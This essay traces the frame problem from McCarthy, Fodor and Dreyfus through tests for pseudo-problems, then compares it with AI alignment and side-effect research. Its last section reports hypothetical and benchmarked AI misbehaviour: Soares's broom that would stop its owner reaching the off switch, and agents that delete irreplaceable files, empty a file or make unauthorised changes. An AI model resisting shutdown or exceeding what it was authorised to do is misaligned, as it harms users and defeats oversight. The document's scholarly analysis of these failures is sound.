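These results are strong evidence against the claim that no machine of this kind could do what people do. Fodor doubted that ordinary computation could respond to relevance, because such computation responds only to the form of each symbol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, he also considered and rejected neural networks as a replacement.

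A transformer is a neural network, but it runs on an ordinary computer, and each of its operations is simple arithmetic on stored numbers. Even so, what the word "tap" contributes depends on the kettle, the child and everything else in the text. Simple operations can evidently add up to a system that responds to relevance, as some of Fodor's critics had said. One working example can refute a claim of impossibility, even if the example is imperfect. People overlook relevant things too, and a system could meet Fodor's looser standard by considering a non-arbitrary sample of the evidence.

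A defender of Fodor could reply that Fodor wanted to explain human thought, and that a machine might do the same job in another way. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the general claim about computation.

Dreyfus's supporters also reply that the models borrow their sense of relevance from people. Brooks's builders chose a few features for their robots, and the people who wrote the training text have, in effect, chosen billions. Heylighen accepts the premise, since he thinks the models absorb human values along with knowledge, and that this is how they focus on what matters. But children also learn much of what matters from other people. The important difference from Brooks's robots is that nobody has to foresee the particular situation. A model can make sense of a child with a cut finger interrupting Anna's tea even if nobody has written about such a scene.

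Dreyfus was probably right that nobody could hand-code the detailed model of human bodies, needs and culture that he thought a machine would require. He did not foresee how much of that model a network could learn from text, at least for tasks that people can describe in words.

### Building and explaining

Whether a capacity exists and how it works are separate questions, and the first can be answered long before the second. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers only discovered in 1971 that it relieves pain by blocking the production of prostaglandins. The discovery also explained why aspirin can damage the stomach, which some prostaglandins protect.

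In *Classical computational models*, Samuels (2018) describes the frame problem as the question of how to explain our "relevance sensitivity" in terms of programs that manipulate symbols. Many philosophers doubt that such an explanation is possible. An explanation based on neural networks would use different terms, but it would still have to describe a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem arguably arises for neural networks too, citing earlier work by Samuels and a paper by two other researchers.

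*Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem* (Haselager and Van Rappard, 1998) responds to the claim that neural networks could easily manage a problem that symbolic programs could not solve. Networks use distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for something and each unit takes part in many patterns. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that this was enough. Such doubts now look too pessimistic as a prediction about what networks would be able to do. They hold up better as a point about explanation, because saying that a network uses distributed representations does not explain why it attends to the finger and neglects the day of the week.

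Another of Samuels's examples shows how the two questions can have different answers. A child who believes that dolphins are fish may at once change many of her conclusions about them when an adult tells her they are mammals. Samuels thought it far from obvious how a neural network could learn so much from a single sentence. A language model can do something similar without changing its parameters, because attention lets the new sentence influence everything that comes after it. But the old associations remain in the parameters, and we have no general account of when the new sentence will override them.

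Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, restated the problem in a way that separates these questions. In her general version, the problem is how to design a machine that uses information well enough to perform competently at the sorts of tasks intelligent agents can do. She thought most researchers had added the assumption that using information intelligently simply is a kind of computation, whereas she saw computation as part of what explains the intelligent use of information.

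Miracchi compares making use of what is relevant to the way an animal regulates its body temperature. Many mechanisms contribute, and when one fails another often compensates, so the ability belongs to the whole coordinated system rather than to any one mechanism. In her updated version of the frame problem, the problem is to explain how computation, a body and an environment can together produce a system that genuinely makes use of what is relevant. An answer would need to describe the mechanisms and the intelligent behaviour, and explain how changes in one affect the other.

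Miracchi also argued that computation alone could only imitate this ability under narrow, controlled conditions. Her example is the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may be spoken or written, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words may not be an invitation if the colleague is a close friend asking how to word one to somebody else. No list of sounds and movements captures the rule. Yet current language models, which have no bodies, handle such cases well in conversation, so her prediction that formal systems would remain brittle has held up poorly. Her defenders can say that the models still do not "genuinely" understand invitations, but then they need to explain what observable difference this would make.

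Her demand for an explanation has held up better. In 2020 she found no general theory of how deep neural networks might solve the problem. Engineers can describe a transformer's mechanisms down to every arithmetical step, and tests like the Remote Labor Index describe the behaviour, but an account connecting the two is mostly missing. Song and colleagues write that language models remain largely black boxes, so researchers usually judge their reasoning by trying prompts and checking the answers. When ProRAC made GPT-4o worse at the puzzles with many connected places, Wu and Liu had the prompts, the answers and the correct solutions, but could only suggest that the long description had made it hard for the model to pick out the relevant information.

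## Which tests tell a real problem from a pseudo-problem, and how do they judge the frame problem?

Logicians can now state what an action changes without listing everything it does not change. Machines can pick out much of what matters to a task, although nobody can fully explain how. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies the law of inertia, the assumption that most things stay as they are, but programmers rely on it without trouble. In the 1980s it was hard to tell which of these problems deserved years of work.

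Since the nineteenth century, physicists and philosophers have looked for ways to tell real problems from pseudo-problems. Some tried to explain what was wrong with pseudo-problems, and others asked what genuine scientific problems have in common. Their work suggests six tests, each of which can mislead.

The word "pseudo-problem" is awkward, so examples help more than a definition. Rosa, in *Is there a norm against inquiry into pseudo-questions?*, points out that if a pseudo-question were not a question, nobody could inquire into one, and there would be no point in warning people not to.

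### Ideas carried into the wrong field

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach brought the German word for pseudo-problem, *Scheinproblem*, into philosophy in 1886. One of his examples was the question of why we see things the right way up when the lens of the eye throws an upside-down image onto the retina. This would be a sensible question in optics. If a projector throws an upside-down picture onto a screen, the audience sees it upside down until someone turns it over. But nobody sits inside the head looking at the retina, so the image doesn't need turning over.

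Mach blamed the "thoughtless transference" of an idea that works in one field into a quite different one. The transfer test, which comes from this diagnosis, is whether the problem arose from carrying a way of thinking from a field where it works into one where it does not.

His colleague and rival Ludwig Boltzmann described a related mistake, in which people carry a useful habit too far. Scientists explain complicated laws by simpler ones so often that they expect an explanation of the simplest laws too. Boltzmann compared this to asking a painter what picture is behind a curtain he has painted.

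The transfer test can reject good questions. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, yet we don't see a hole there. Mach thought that how the gap gets filled was not a real problem. Neuroscientists have since found that some cells in the visual cortex of monkeys respond to a bar crossing the blind spot much as if the eye had registered the whole bar, so at least part of the question had an answer. Mach also dismissed the question of how chemical processes in the nerves could produce a sensation of green. Many philosophers now call a very similar question the hard problem of consciousness and consider it open.

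The test's weak point is that we often cannot tell whether an idea works in a new field until someone tries it there. Charles Darwin, for example, arrived at natural selection partly by taking an argument from an essay on human population and food supply and applying it to animals and plants.

### Confused concepts and false assumptions

In *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894), the physicist Heinrich Hertz observed that people kept asking about the nature of force but never about the nature of gold. He argued that we know the nature of gold no better. People asked about force because physicists had connected the word with more ideas than they could reconcile.

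One of Hertz's examples was a stone whirled round on a string. The hand pulls the stone inwards, and by Newton's third law the stone pulls back on the hand. Physicists commonly attributed this pull to a "centrifugal force" in the stone. Hertz asked whether this force was anything more than the stone's inertia, its tendency to keep moving in a straight line, which the equations already included as its mass. Counting inertia again as a force made the concept of force confusing.

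Hertz wanted physicists to remove such contradictions. They would still have no answer to "What is the nature of force?", but they would "cease to ask illegitimate questions". His treatment suggests the presupposition test, which means checking whether a problem rests on an assumption that we can drop without loss. People who ask about the nature of force assume it has a hidden nature beyond its role in mechanics. Physicists can drop that assumption and still predict where the stone will go.

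The philosopher Roy Sorensen agrees that challenging what everyone takes for granted is a good way to dissolve a problem. But Sorensen considers it a mistake to define a pseudo-problem as a question with a false presupposition. The history of the steam engine shows why. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get out of heat, and assumed that heat was a fluid that nothing could destroy. There is no such fluid, but Carnot's question makes sense without it. Later physicists found that an engine can turn at most this fraction of its heat into work:

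1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>

The temperatures are those of the surroundings and the boiler, measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third. A critic who dismissed Carnot's problem because it assumed a non-existent fluid would have rejected a very useful engineering question. So after finding a false assumption, we still have to check whether anyone can restate the problem without it.

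### Carnap's geographers

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a criterion of meaning in *Pseudo Problems in Philosophy* (1928). He imagined two geographers who go to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist, who believes in a world outside our minds, and the other is an idealist, who believes that only minds and their perceptions are real. They agree on whether the mountain is there and on its position, shape and height. But the realist adds that the mountain is real, and the idealist denies this. Neither can suggest an observation that would favor one side, so Carnap concluded that both claims were meaningless.

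By Carnap's criterion, a statement has "factual content" if we can conceive of an experience that would support it or its opposite, and can describe what that experience would be like. This is less strict than requiring that we know how to test the statement. We can test whether there is a three-legged table in the next room by looking. Nobody knows how to test whether a particular shade of red causes terror in anyone who sees it, because nobody knows where to find such a shade. Carnap still counted that claim as meaningful, since we can describe the experience of seeing the colour and feeling the terror. He did not count "this rock is sad" as meaningful, because it describes no possible experience, even though it is grammatical.

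According to Cordes's *Rudolf Carnaps verschiedene Scheinproblemkonzeptionen*, Carnap's idea of a pseudo-problem changed over four phases up to 1935, so the example of the geographers does not give his final view. But his demand can be adapted into the solution test, which a problem passes if someone can say what result would count as solving it. This test has to be broader than Carnap's criterion because a result in mathematics is a proof, while one in engineering may be a machine.

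A real problem can fail part of this test for years. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula of logic was valid. Mathematicians would have recognised such a procedure if someone had found one, but they could not have said what would prove that none existed, because "mechanical procedure" had no exact definition. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936, in the course of proving that no such procedure exists.

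A hopeless problem can also pass. Anyone can describe a perpetual motion machine well enough to recognise one, and physics rules it out.

### Constraints and settings

Scientists often know a good deal about a solution before they find it. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asked how far a problem consists of the constraints its solution has to meet. His example was black-body radiation, the light inside a closed, hot cavity such as an oven. Physicists worked on this problem from 1859 to 1900.

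Gustav Kirchhoff had shown that this light depends on the temperature of the oven but not on what the walls are made of. The problem was to find a formula for *u*(*ν*, *T*), the energy at each frequency *ν* when the temperature is *T*. At first physicists knew very little about the formula. In the 1890s Wilhelm Wien showed that it had to have this form:

*u*(*ν*, *T*) = *ν*³ *f*(*ν*/*T*)

After that, physicists no longer had to look for a function of two variables. They needed only *f*, which depends on the single number *ν*/*T*. Wien's form also agrees with an earlier finding that the total energy is proportional to *T*⁴. To see this, write *x* for *ν*/*T* and add up the energy over all frequencies:

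∫ *ν*³ *f*(*ν*/*T*) d*ν* = *T*⁴ ∫ *x*³ *f*(*x*) d*x*

The integral on the right is the same at every temperature. In 1900 new measurements ruled out the leading candidate for *f*, and within weeks Max Planck found one that fitted, *f*(*x*) = *a*/(e^(*bx*) − 1), where *a* and *b* are constants. Physicists had not known the answer before then, but they had learned more and more of the constraints it had to meet. A problem can therefore pass the solution test to a degree, because people may be able to state some constraints and not others.

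In *Scientific Problems* (1980), Nickles later proposed a "constraint-inclusion" model, which treats constraints as part of a problem. But then it seems that anyone who drops a constraint has moved to a different problem. Lugg had already resisted a similar view in *Overdetermined Problems in Science* (1978), because it would mean that Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and Copernicus, who put the Sun there, worked on different problems. Lugg thought it more sensible to say that both were trying to explain how the planets move.

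Lugg called a problem "overdetermined" if no solution fits everything people already accept. In the 1830s the geologist Louis Agassiz wanted to explain why huge boulders lay in the Jura mountains, far from any rock they could have come from. Floods, floating ice and mudslides did not fit the evidence. Jean de Charpentier suggested that the Alps had once been higher, so their glaciers had reached further. But the boulders in the Jura were larger and less rounded than those Alpine glaciers were still leaving behind. Agassiz proposed an ice age instead. This conflicted with the accepted view that the Earth had been cooling steadily since it formed and so should have been warmer in the past. Geologists could explain the boulders only by giving up something they believed.

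Such problems differ from what Planck called phantom problems, which have no solution in any setting. Lugg repeats three of Planck's examples: building a perpetual motion machine, describing the ether, and turning one metal into another. The last is a poor example if it covers every method. Alchemists could not have solved it by chemical means, but in 1980 physicists in California used a particle accelerator to turn a minute amount of bismuth into gold.

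The persistence test, which comes from Lugg's discussion, checks whether a difficulty returns when people give up the framework in which they first stated it. The boulders in the Jura still needed explaining, whatever geologists believed about the Earth's temperature. But a difficulty can also persist because the new framework contains the same mistake as the old one. Physicists kept looking for the properties of the ether after they moved from thinking of light as a mechanical vibration to thinking of it as an electromagnetic wave, because both theories seemed to need something for the waves to travel in.

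Philosophical problems may have a similar structure. Harbecke, in *Was ist ein philosophisches Problem?* (2024), defines them partly as minimal sets of statements that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The relevance problem fits this well:

- people quickly find what is relevant to a task;
- to find what is relevant, a thinker has to examine everything it knows;
- nobody can quickly examine everything they know.

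Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. Most replies to Fodor reject the statement in the middle.

### Progress and practical need

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, judged theories by how many problems they solve and how important those problems are. Laudan (1981) explains in *The Philosophy of Progress* that a theory solves a problem if it implies the puzzling fact, given suitable starting conditions, whether or not the theory is true. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre of the universe.

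Noretta Koertge objected in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* that this view would make every crank successful. Laudan replied that scientists compare how well whole theories perform, so a crank who accounts for a single fact gets little credit.

Similarly, a problem passes the progress test if work on it yields smaller problems that get solved. Black-body radiation passed this test long before 1900. But a hopeless search can also produce useful results. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while trying to extract gold from urine. The test is more reliable if the smaller problems are parts of the original one, and discovering phosphorus was not part of extracting gold.

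A lack of progress is weaker evidence of a pseudo-problem than it may seem. Laudan regarded separating science from everything else as a pseudo-problem, and challenged critics to name an aim or method that all the sciences share and no other discipline uses. Their failure would be a good reason to work on something else, but a later attempt might still succeed, because the failure would not explain what was wrong with the question. Mach gave that kind of explanation for the question about the upside-down image.

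Many problems come from practical needs rather than theories. *Research Problems* (Elliott, 2019) argues that the classical accounts concentrate on intellectual problems, and offers a framework that also covers applied ones. *Problems and Questions in Scientific Practice* (2016) lists ameliorating a problem and addressing a question as separate goals. Scurvy shows the difference. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to pairs of sick sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind had found a way to reduce the problem, but no one knew which substance in the fruit worked until chemists identified vitamin C around 1930.

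This focus on practical needs leads to the harm test of whether something goes wrong in practice when people ignore the problem. Sailors who ignored scurvy died of it. But some real problems in pure mathematics do no such harm. Mathematicians had no proof of Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years, and nothing went wrong in practice. People can also misunderstand the cause of a real harm. In the 1840s reformers in London blamed disease on foul-smelling air, and had sewage flushed into the Thames to get rid of the smell. Many people drank from the river, and cholera spreads through water. The deaths showed that London had a problem, but not that "How do we get rid of the smell?" was the right way to state it.

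### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Some problems are real even though nobody can say exactly when they are solved. An architect designing a house has no definite test for the right design, and the client may discover what they want only by looking at drawings. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, discussed such cases in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He thought there was no sharp boundary between ill-structured problems and well-structured ones, such as proving a theorem from given axioms.

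Simon added that any problem will seem ill structured to a machine that works one step at a time and has a very large memory of potentially relevant information. Dennett's robot R1D1, which never stopped deducing, was such a machine. But Simon was far more hopeful than Fodor and saw no reason to think AI would need new concepts or techniques to deal with such problems. He was right that machines could learn to deal with many of them, but the transformer was a new technique, and it came more than forty years later.

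In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described still harder social problems, which they called "wicked". They credited the term to the management scientist C. West Churchman, according to the University of Washington's *Problem Formulation* (2017). Their list of ten characteristics, reproduced by the arts organisation FoAM, includes having no definitive formulation and no stopping rule. Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, not true or false, and every attempt counts because there is no chance to learn by trial and error.

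City traffic is a typical example. Planners may see it as a shortage of roads, an excess of cars, or a result of building homes too far from workplaces. Each view leads to a different solution, and a new motorway is hard to undo. Nobody can say what would finally solve the problem, but people can tell when traffic gets worse. Wicked problems therefore form a third category. They have no settled standard for a solution, so they are not well posed in that sense, but it would be a mistake to ignore them as pseudo-problems.

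### Scoring the frame problem

The table applies the six tests to three versions of the frame problem. "Real" means the test counts in favour of a genuine problem, "pseudo" means it counts against one, and "mixed" means it does both. The list of tests and all the scores are this report's own, and someone who weighs the history differently could change several entries.

| Test | Logical: how to state what an action changes | Relevance: how to find what matters | Inertia: what justifies assuming that things stay the same |
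|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | Real: a compact set of axioms that gives the right conclusions | Mixed: people would recognise a machine that copes, but disagree about what would explain it | Pseudo: nobody can say what would justify the assumption without relying on it |
| Presupposition | Real: anyone who wants to prove that a plan will work needs a logical description of actions | Real: we can drop the demand to miss nothing, but a thinker must still find what matters | Mixed: engineers can stop asking for a general justification without loss; many philosophers think they cannot |
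| Transfer | Pseudo: McCarthy took logic from mathematics, where facts never change, into a changing world | Mixed: Fodor modelled one person's thinking on science, but Dennett's robots have the difficulty without that comparison | Pseudo: critics took a demand for ultimate justification from philosophy into engineering |
| Persistence | Mixed: it returned in nonmonotonic logics and in robots with planners, but not in robots that only react | Real: it returned with scripts, with Brooks's robots and with the global workspace | Real: Hume raised a similar question long before computers, and a neural network must also make assumptions to generalise |
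| Progress | Real: logicians solved the Yale shooting problem and many others | Mixed: machines have improved a great deal, explanations much less | Pseudo: Goodman sharpened the question, but no part of it has an agreed answer |
| Cost | Real: programs fail to prove that sound plans work, or programmers write hundreds of extra axioms | Real: the robot gets blown up | Pseudo: programs work without a justification |

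The disagreements between the tests are more informative than their total score. We should not simply add up the scores, because there is no reason to weight the tests equally and because they overlap. An assumption that can be dropped without loss is often one whose consequences nobody needs to worry about.

The transfer test wrongly classes the logical version of the frame problem as a pseudo-problem. Mathematical logic needs no rules about change, because mathematical facts, such as seven being prime, don't change. A critic could reasonably have concluded that the frame problem was a side effect of McCarthy using the wrong tool. Reiter then solved the problem within classical logic, at least where someone can list every cause of every change, so the difficulty was soluble even though McCarthy's choice of tool had caused it.

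The persistence and cost tests give different results for inertia. The question keeps coming back because any system that learns from experience has to assume that some patterns will continue. Yet a robot's designer can assume that colours persist without first answering Hume. In Elliott's terms, there is a question to address but no practical problem to ameliorate. The four "pseudo" scores are therefore good evidence that engineers can leave the question alone, but poor evidence that it is meaningless. Boltzmann's curtain illustrates the suspicion that no deeper justification exists, but gives no evidence for it.

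### What people could have known in 1987

The table relies on hindsight. Laudan argued that we should judge scientists by the evidence they had at the time. Sixteenth-century astronomers, for example, had no good reason to accept Copernicus's theory as the best available, though it was rational for them to explore it. Laudan also thought it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, though geologists now accept a similar one.

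By 1987, Hanks and McDermott had published the Yale shooting problem, Dennett had told the story of the three robots, and Fodor had invented the fridgeon. Brooks was building his first robots. Reiter published his solution four years later, and nothing like a modern language model existed yet.

The cost test would already have worked well. Programmers knew that sound plans could lack a proof and that their programs worked only with carefully adjusted facts. They also left fridgeons out of their programs without harm. Someone using this test would have expected engineers to keep working on the logical and relevance problems and to ignore the justification of inertia, which is roughly what happened. The test would not have shown whether the logical problem or the relevance problem had a solution.

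The persistence test would also have been useful for the relevance problem. That problem had already survived the move from separate facts to Minsky's frames and Schank's scripts, which was a reason to expect that it would survive other changes of framework. It did, when roboticists gave up central models of the world. The evidence was less clear for the logical version. That problem had returned in nonmonotonic logic, but Brooks's robots suggested that some machines could avoid it altogether.

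The solution test would have given the right answer for the logical version, in the limited sense that logicians knew what they were looking for. It would also have shown that the relevance problem had two parts: building a robot like Dennett's snack-maker and explaining human thought. People could have recognised such a robot without any theory of how it worked. Engineers might plausibly have achieved one goal without the other, but few people in the debate distinguished them.

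The progress test would have been much less helpful, because two informed people could have applied it to the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions. After 18 years of work on the logical version, the leading nonmonotonic logics could not handle a story with four axioms, and in 1987 McDermott published an essay doubting that the whole logical approach would succeed. A more patient observer might have counted the Yale shooting problem itself as progress, because it gave logicians an exact case for testing new methods. Andrew Haas also put forward the idea behind explanation closure in 1987.

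Anyone who judged the problem of relevance in 1987 by progress so far would have been pessimistic, as Fodor was. In 1986 three researchers had published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method still used to train language models. In hindsight the paper was progress on the problem, but hardly anybody could have known then that it would lead to systems that give sensible advice about a flooded kitchen.

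The presupposition test also depended on later events. Dreyfus wanted to drop the assumption that a mind reasons over stored, sentence-like descriptions. Showing that an assumption can be dropped without loss requires an alternative that works as well without it, and in 1987 nobody had one. Physicists were in a similar position with the ether before Einstein. Language models work without a stored list of sentences, but engineers still had to build systems that could find what was relevant.

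The transfer test would have been the worst guide, because it counted against the only version of the frame problem that logicians later solved. It would have given a sensible result on inertia, but only if the person using it already knew that engineers could manage without a justification.

This trial is small and biased. All three cases come from one history, and it is easy to choose good tests once the outcome is known. In 1987 the cost and persistence tests gave good reasons to keep working on relevance, as Laudan thought astronomers had good reasons to explore Copernicus's theory. But the tests gave no reason to expect that the first machines to handle relevance across a wide range of situations would learn to do so by predicting the next word.

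## How far does the comparison between the frame problem and alignment hold?

In McCarthy's logic, the formula for an action specifies the few properties that the action changes and by itself implies nothing about the rest. Russell's argument concerns a similar gap in an AI system's objective, which leaves some variables unconstrained. When McCarthy and Hayes described looking up a number, they did not mention that the telephone would still be there afterwards. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room is just as unlikely to mention that the vase in its path should stay intact.

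### The broom and the cauldron

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrated this gap with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it goes on fetching water long after the cauldron is full. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined that Mickey had programmed the broom to choose actions with a high expected score. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Then:

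expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Once the water reaches the brim, the broom's program might assign a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, since there could be a slow leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. Suppose each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. One more bucket raises the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9995. After ten, the doubt is down to about one in a million, and an eleventh would still raise the score a little. Water on the floor does not lower the score, so the program always chooses another bucket.

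Mickey could subtract 0.0001 from the broom's score for each bucket. The first three extra buckets add 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125 to the probability that the cauldron is full, but the fourth adds only 0.0000625, so the broom stops after three. This solves the problem only for buckets. If switching the broom off would make a full cauldron even slightly less likely, the broom would still score higher by stopping Mickey from reaching the switch, because Mickey has subtracted nothing for that.

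Only one of Mickey's two mistakes resembles the frame problem. He left out other things he cared about, such as a dry floor, much as a programmer might leave out frame axioms. His other mistake was telling the broom to maximise a probability, which can always go a little higher. McCarthy's program, by contrast, searched for a proof that a plan would work and could stop when it found one.

### Negative side effects

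AI safety researchers call damage of this kind a negative side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists avoiding it among five problems ready for experiments. Its example is a robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to move a box. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others. The paper cites the frame problem only in a footnote, which calls the difficulty intuitively related to it.

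Logicians had replaced hundreds of frame axioms with a compact rule, and safety researchers hoped to do the same for the list of things, such as vases, that a system should not break. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, described this work on the podcast AXRP in 2021 as "minimalistic value alignment". A general preference for low impact might be easier to capture than human values, which are complicated. Arbital's *Low impact* likewise expresses the hope that reducing side effects has "a simple core" that a system could learn with a manageable amount of training.

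The simplest rule is to penalise any difference between the present state of the world and its initial state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the agent would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better rule would compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

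It is also unclear how to measure the difference. A spinning fan is constantly changing if we describe the position of its blades, but not if we record only that it is switched on. Fodor's fridgeons raised the same difficulty for the law of inertia.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, discussed the link with the frame problem in their introduction and proposed a formal remedy. They argued that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it. They therefore added an extra reward to the one for the present task:

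*r*<sub>aux</sub>(*s*) = *β* *D*(*s*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*i*) *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*), where *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) = E[*γ*^(*N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*))]

Each future task *i* consists of reaching one particular state of the world, and *s* is the current state. The other symbols mean the following:

- *N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the number of steps that the best route from *s* to that state takes, and E averages over chance;
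- *γ* is slightly less than 1, so distant goals count for less and unreachable ones for nothing;
- *F*(*i*) is the probability that *i* will be the next task, which Krakovna and colleagues made equal for all possible states;
- *D*(*s*) is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − *γ* at each step before that;
- *β* sets the importance of future tasks relative to the present one.

For example, let *γ* be 0.99 and *β* be 1. Suppose there are four equally likely future tasks, each ten steps away, and two of them need an intact vase. Since 0.99^10 is about 0.90, the agent gets an extra 0.90 if it finishes with the vase intact and 0.45 if it has broken it. With a reward of 1 for the present task, and ignoring the small rewards along the way, going round the vase is worth 1.90 and breaking it 1.45. If the detour takes two more steps, its value falls by about 2% but stays well above 1.45.

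This reward has an unwanted effect when other people are around. If someone is about to eat some sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon become impossible, so the agent does better by taking it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compared *s* with *s*′, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They then used the larger of the two distances:

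*V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *s*′) = E[*γ*^max(*N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*), *N*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*′))]

By default the person eats the sushi, so a task that needs it is infinitely far from *s*′ and is worth 0 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking the sushi. Breaking the vase still reduces the agent's reward, because the vase would have survived by default.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that if every action has a definite outcome, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy. They also tested the method in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per run.

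| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Trapping the box | World with two boxes | World with three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, without a default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| For future tasks, with a default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
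| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the starting state fails with the box because the agent has to push the box to reach its goal and cannot restore that state whichever way it pushes, so it loses no more reward by pushing the box into a corner. The future-task reward does better because a box in a corner rules out more future tasks than a box that can still move. But the exact calculation of this reward ran out of memory in the world with three boxes, and the neural network was less reliable.

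The method also requires someone to make choices. Krakovna and colleagues assumed that a suitable default policy was available. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noted that doing nothing would probably cause a crash if an AI system were driving a car on a motorway. They also described a chemical plant whose AI controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Lindner and colleagues concluded that impact penalties still need some notion of which effects are bad, which researchers had hoped to avoid specifying.

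### Side effects in language-model agents

Most of this work was about agents that learn from a numerical reward. Many of today's agents are language models that take instructions in words and can explain why people dislike broken vases, but they still cause side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as damage, except for some routine bookkeeping. Like a good solution to the frame problem, this method doesn't require anyone to list what should stay the same. The method works because office software records every change as a separate operation.

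The models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. Many of the changes followed ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases but often guessed. Without the ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write and run code. In one task, an agent had to add the contents of one file to another so that running the program again would not add them twice. It did this by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing the particular harm being tested for. These figures show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes as weaker ones, but not how often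 agents cause harm in everyday work, because Chen and colleagues searched for tasks on which weaker agents had caused harm.

### Predicting damage and avoiding it

The law of inertia determines what a program infers about things that nobody has mentioned, but it does not prevent the program from changing them. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper's framework avoids the frame problem by having each action's description list everything the action changes. The agent can therefore predict exactly which files will disappear, but this does not stop it from deleting them.

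Weld and Etzioni therefore added separate constraints, all of which someone has to write. One might require that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. This constraint overrides the user's orders, so the agent must back up a file before deleting it, or refuse. Under a weaker kind of constraint, the agent tidies up afterwards, for example by recompressing files once it has read them, unless this conflicts with the user's goal.

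Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, show the same gap in a planning method that has the law of inertia built in. A state is a set of facts, and each action removes some facts and adds others:

new state = (old state − removed facts) ∪ added facts

All other facts persist automatically. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses on the way to a factory, and animals cannot enter those squares. The planner can predict exactly where the oil will be, but the direct route still cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three places they might want to reach. A different plan, in which the truck cleans up some of the oil, cuts them off from only one of those places. Both plans achieve the stated goal, so the planner has no basis for choosing the cleaner one without a further criterion.

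An agent still needs to predict what its actions will do. Dennett's first robot could not have saved its battery by being careful, because it had not foreseen what would happen to the bomb. A solution to the frame problem therefore gives an agent part of what it needs to avoid side effects.

The default is also less reliable as a rule for action than as a rule for belief. Most things stay as they are when someone acts. But a robot following the rule "change nothing that the goal does not mention" could not break eggs for an omelette unless the order mentioned eggs.

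### Facts and values

Everyone who discussed the Yale shooting problem agreed on how the story should end, so logicians could check whether a formula gave the right answer. But a complete physical description of the room would not settle whether breaking the vase mattered, because the vase might be an heirloom or something its owner meant to throw away. Arbital's *Low impact* calls the question of which things to leave undisturbed "value-laden".

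Alignment is only partly normative, however. Großmann separates the question of what the target should be from the questions of what people want and how this changes over time. The last two are largely factual. In many cases, such as that of the irreplaceable files, nobody disputes the values either.

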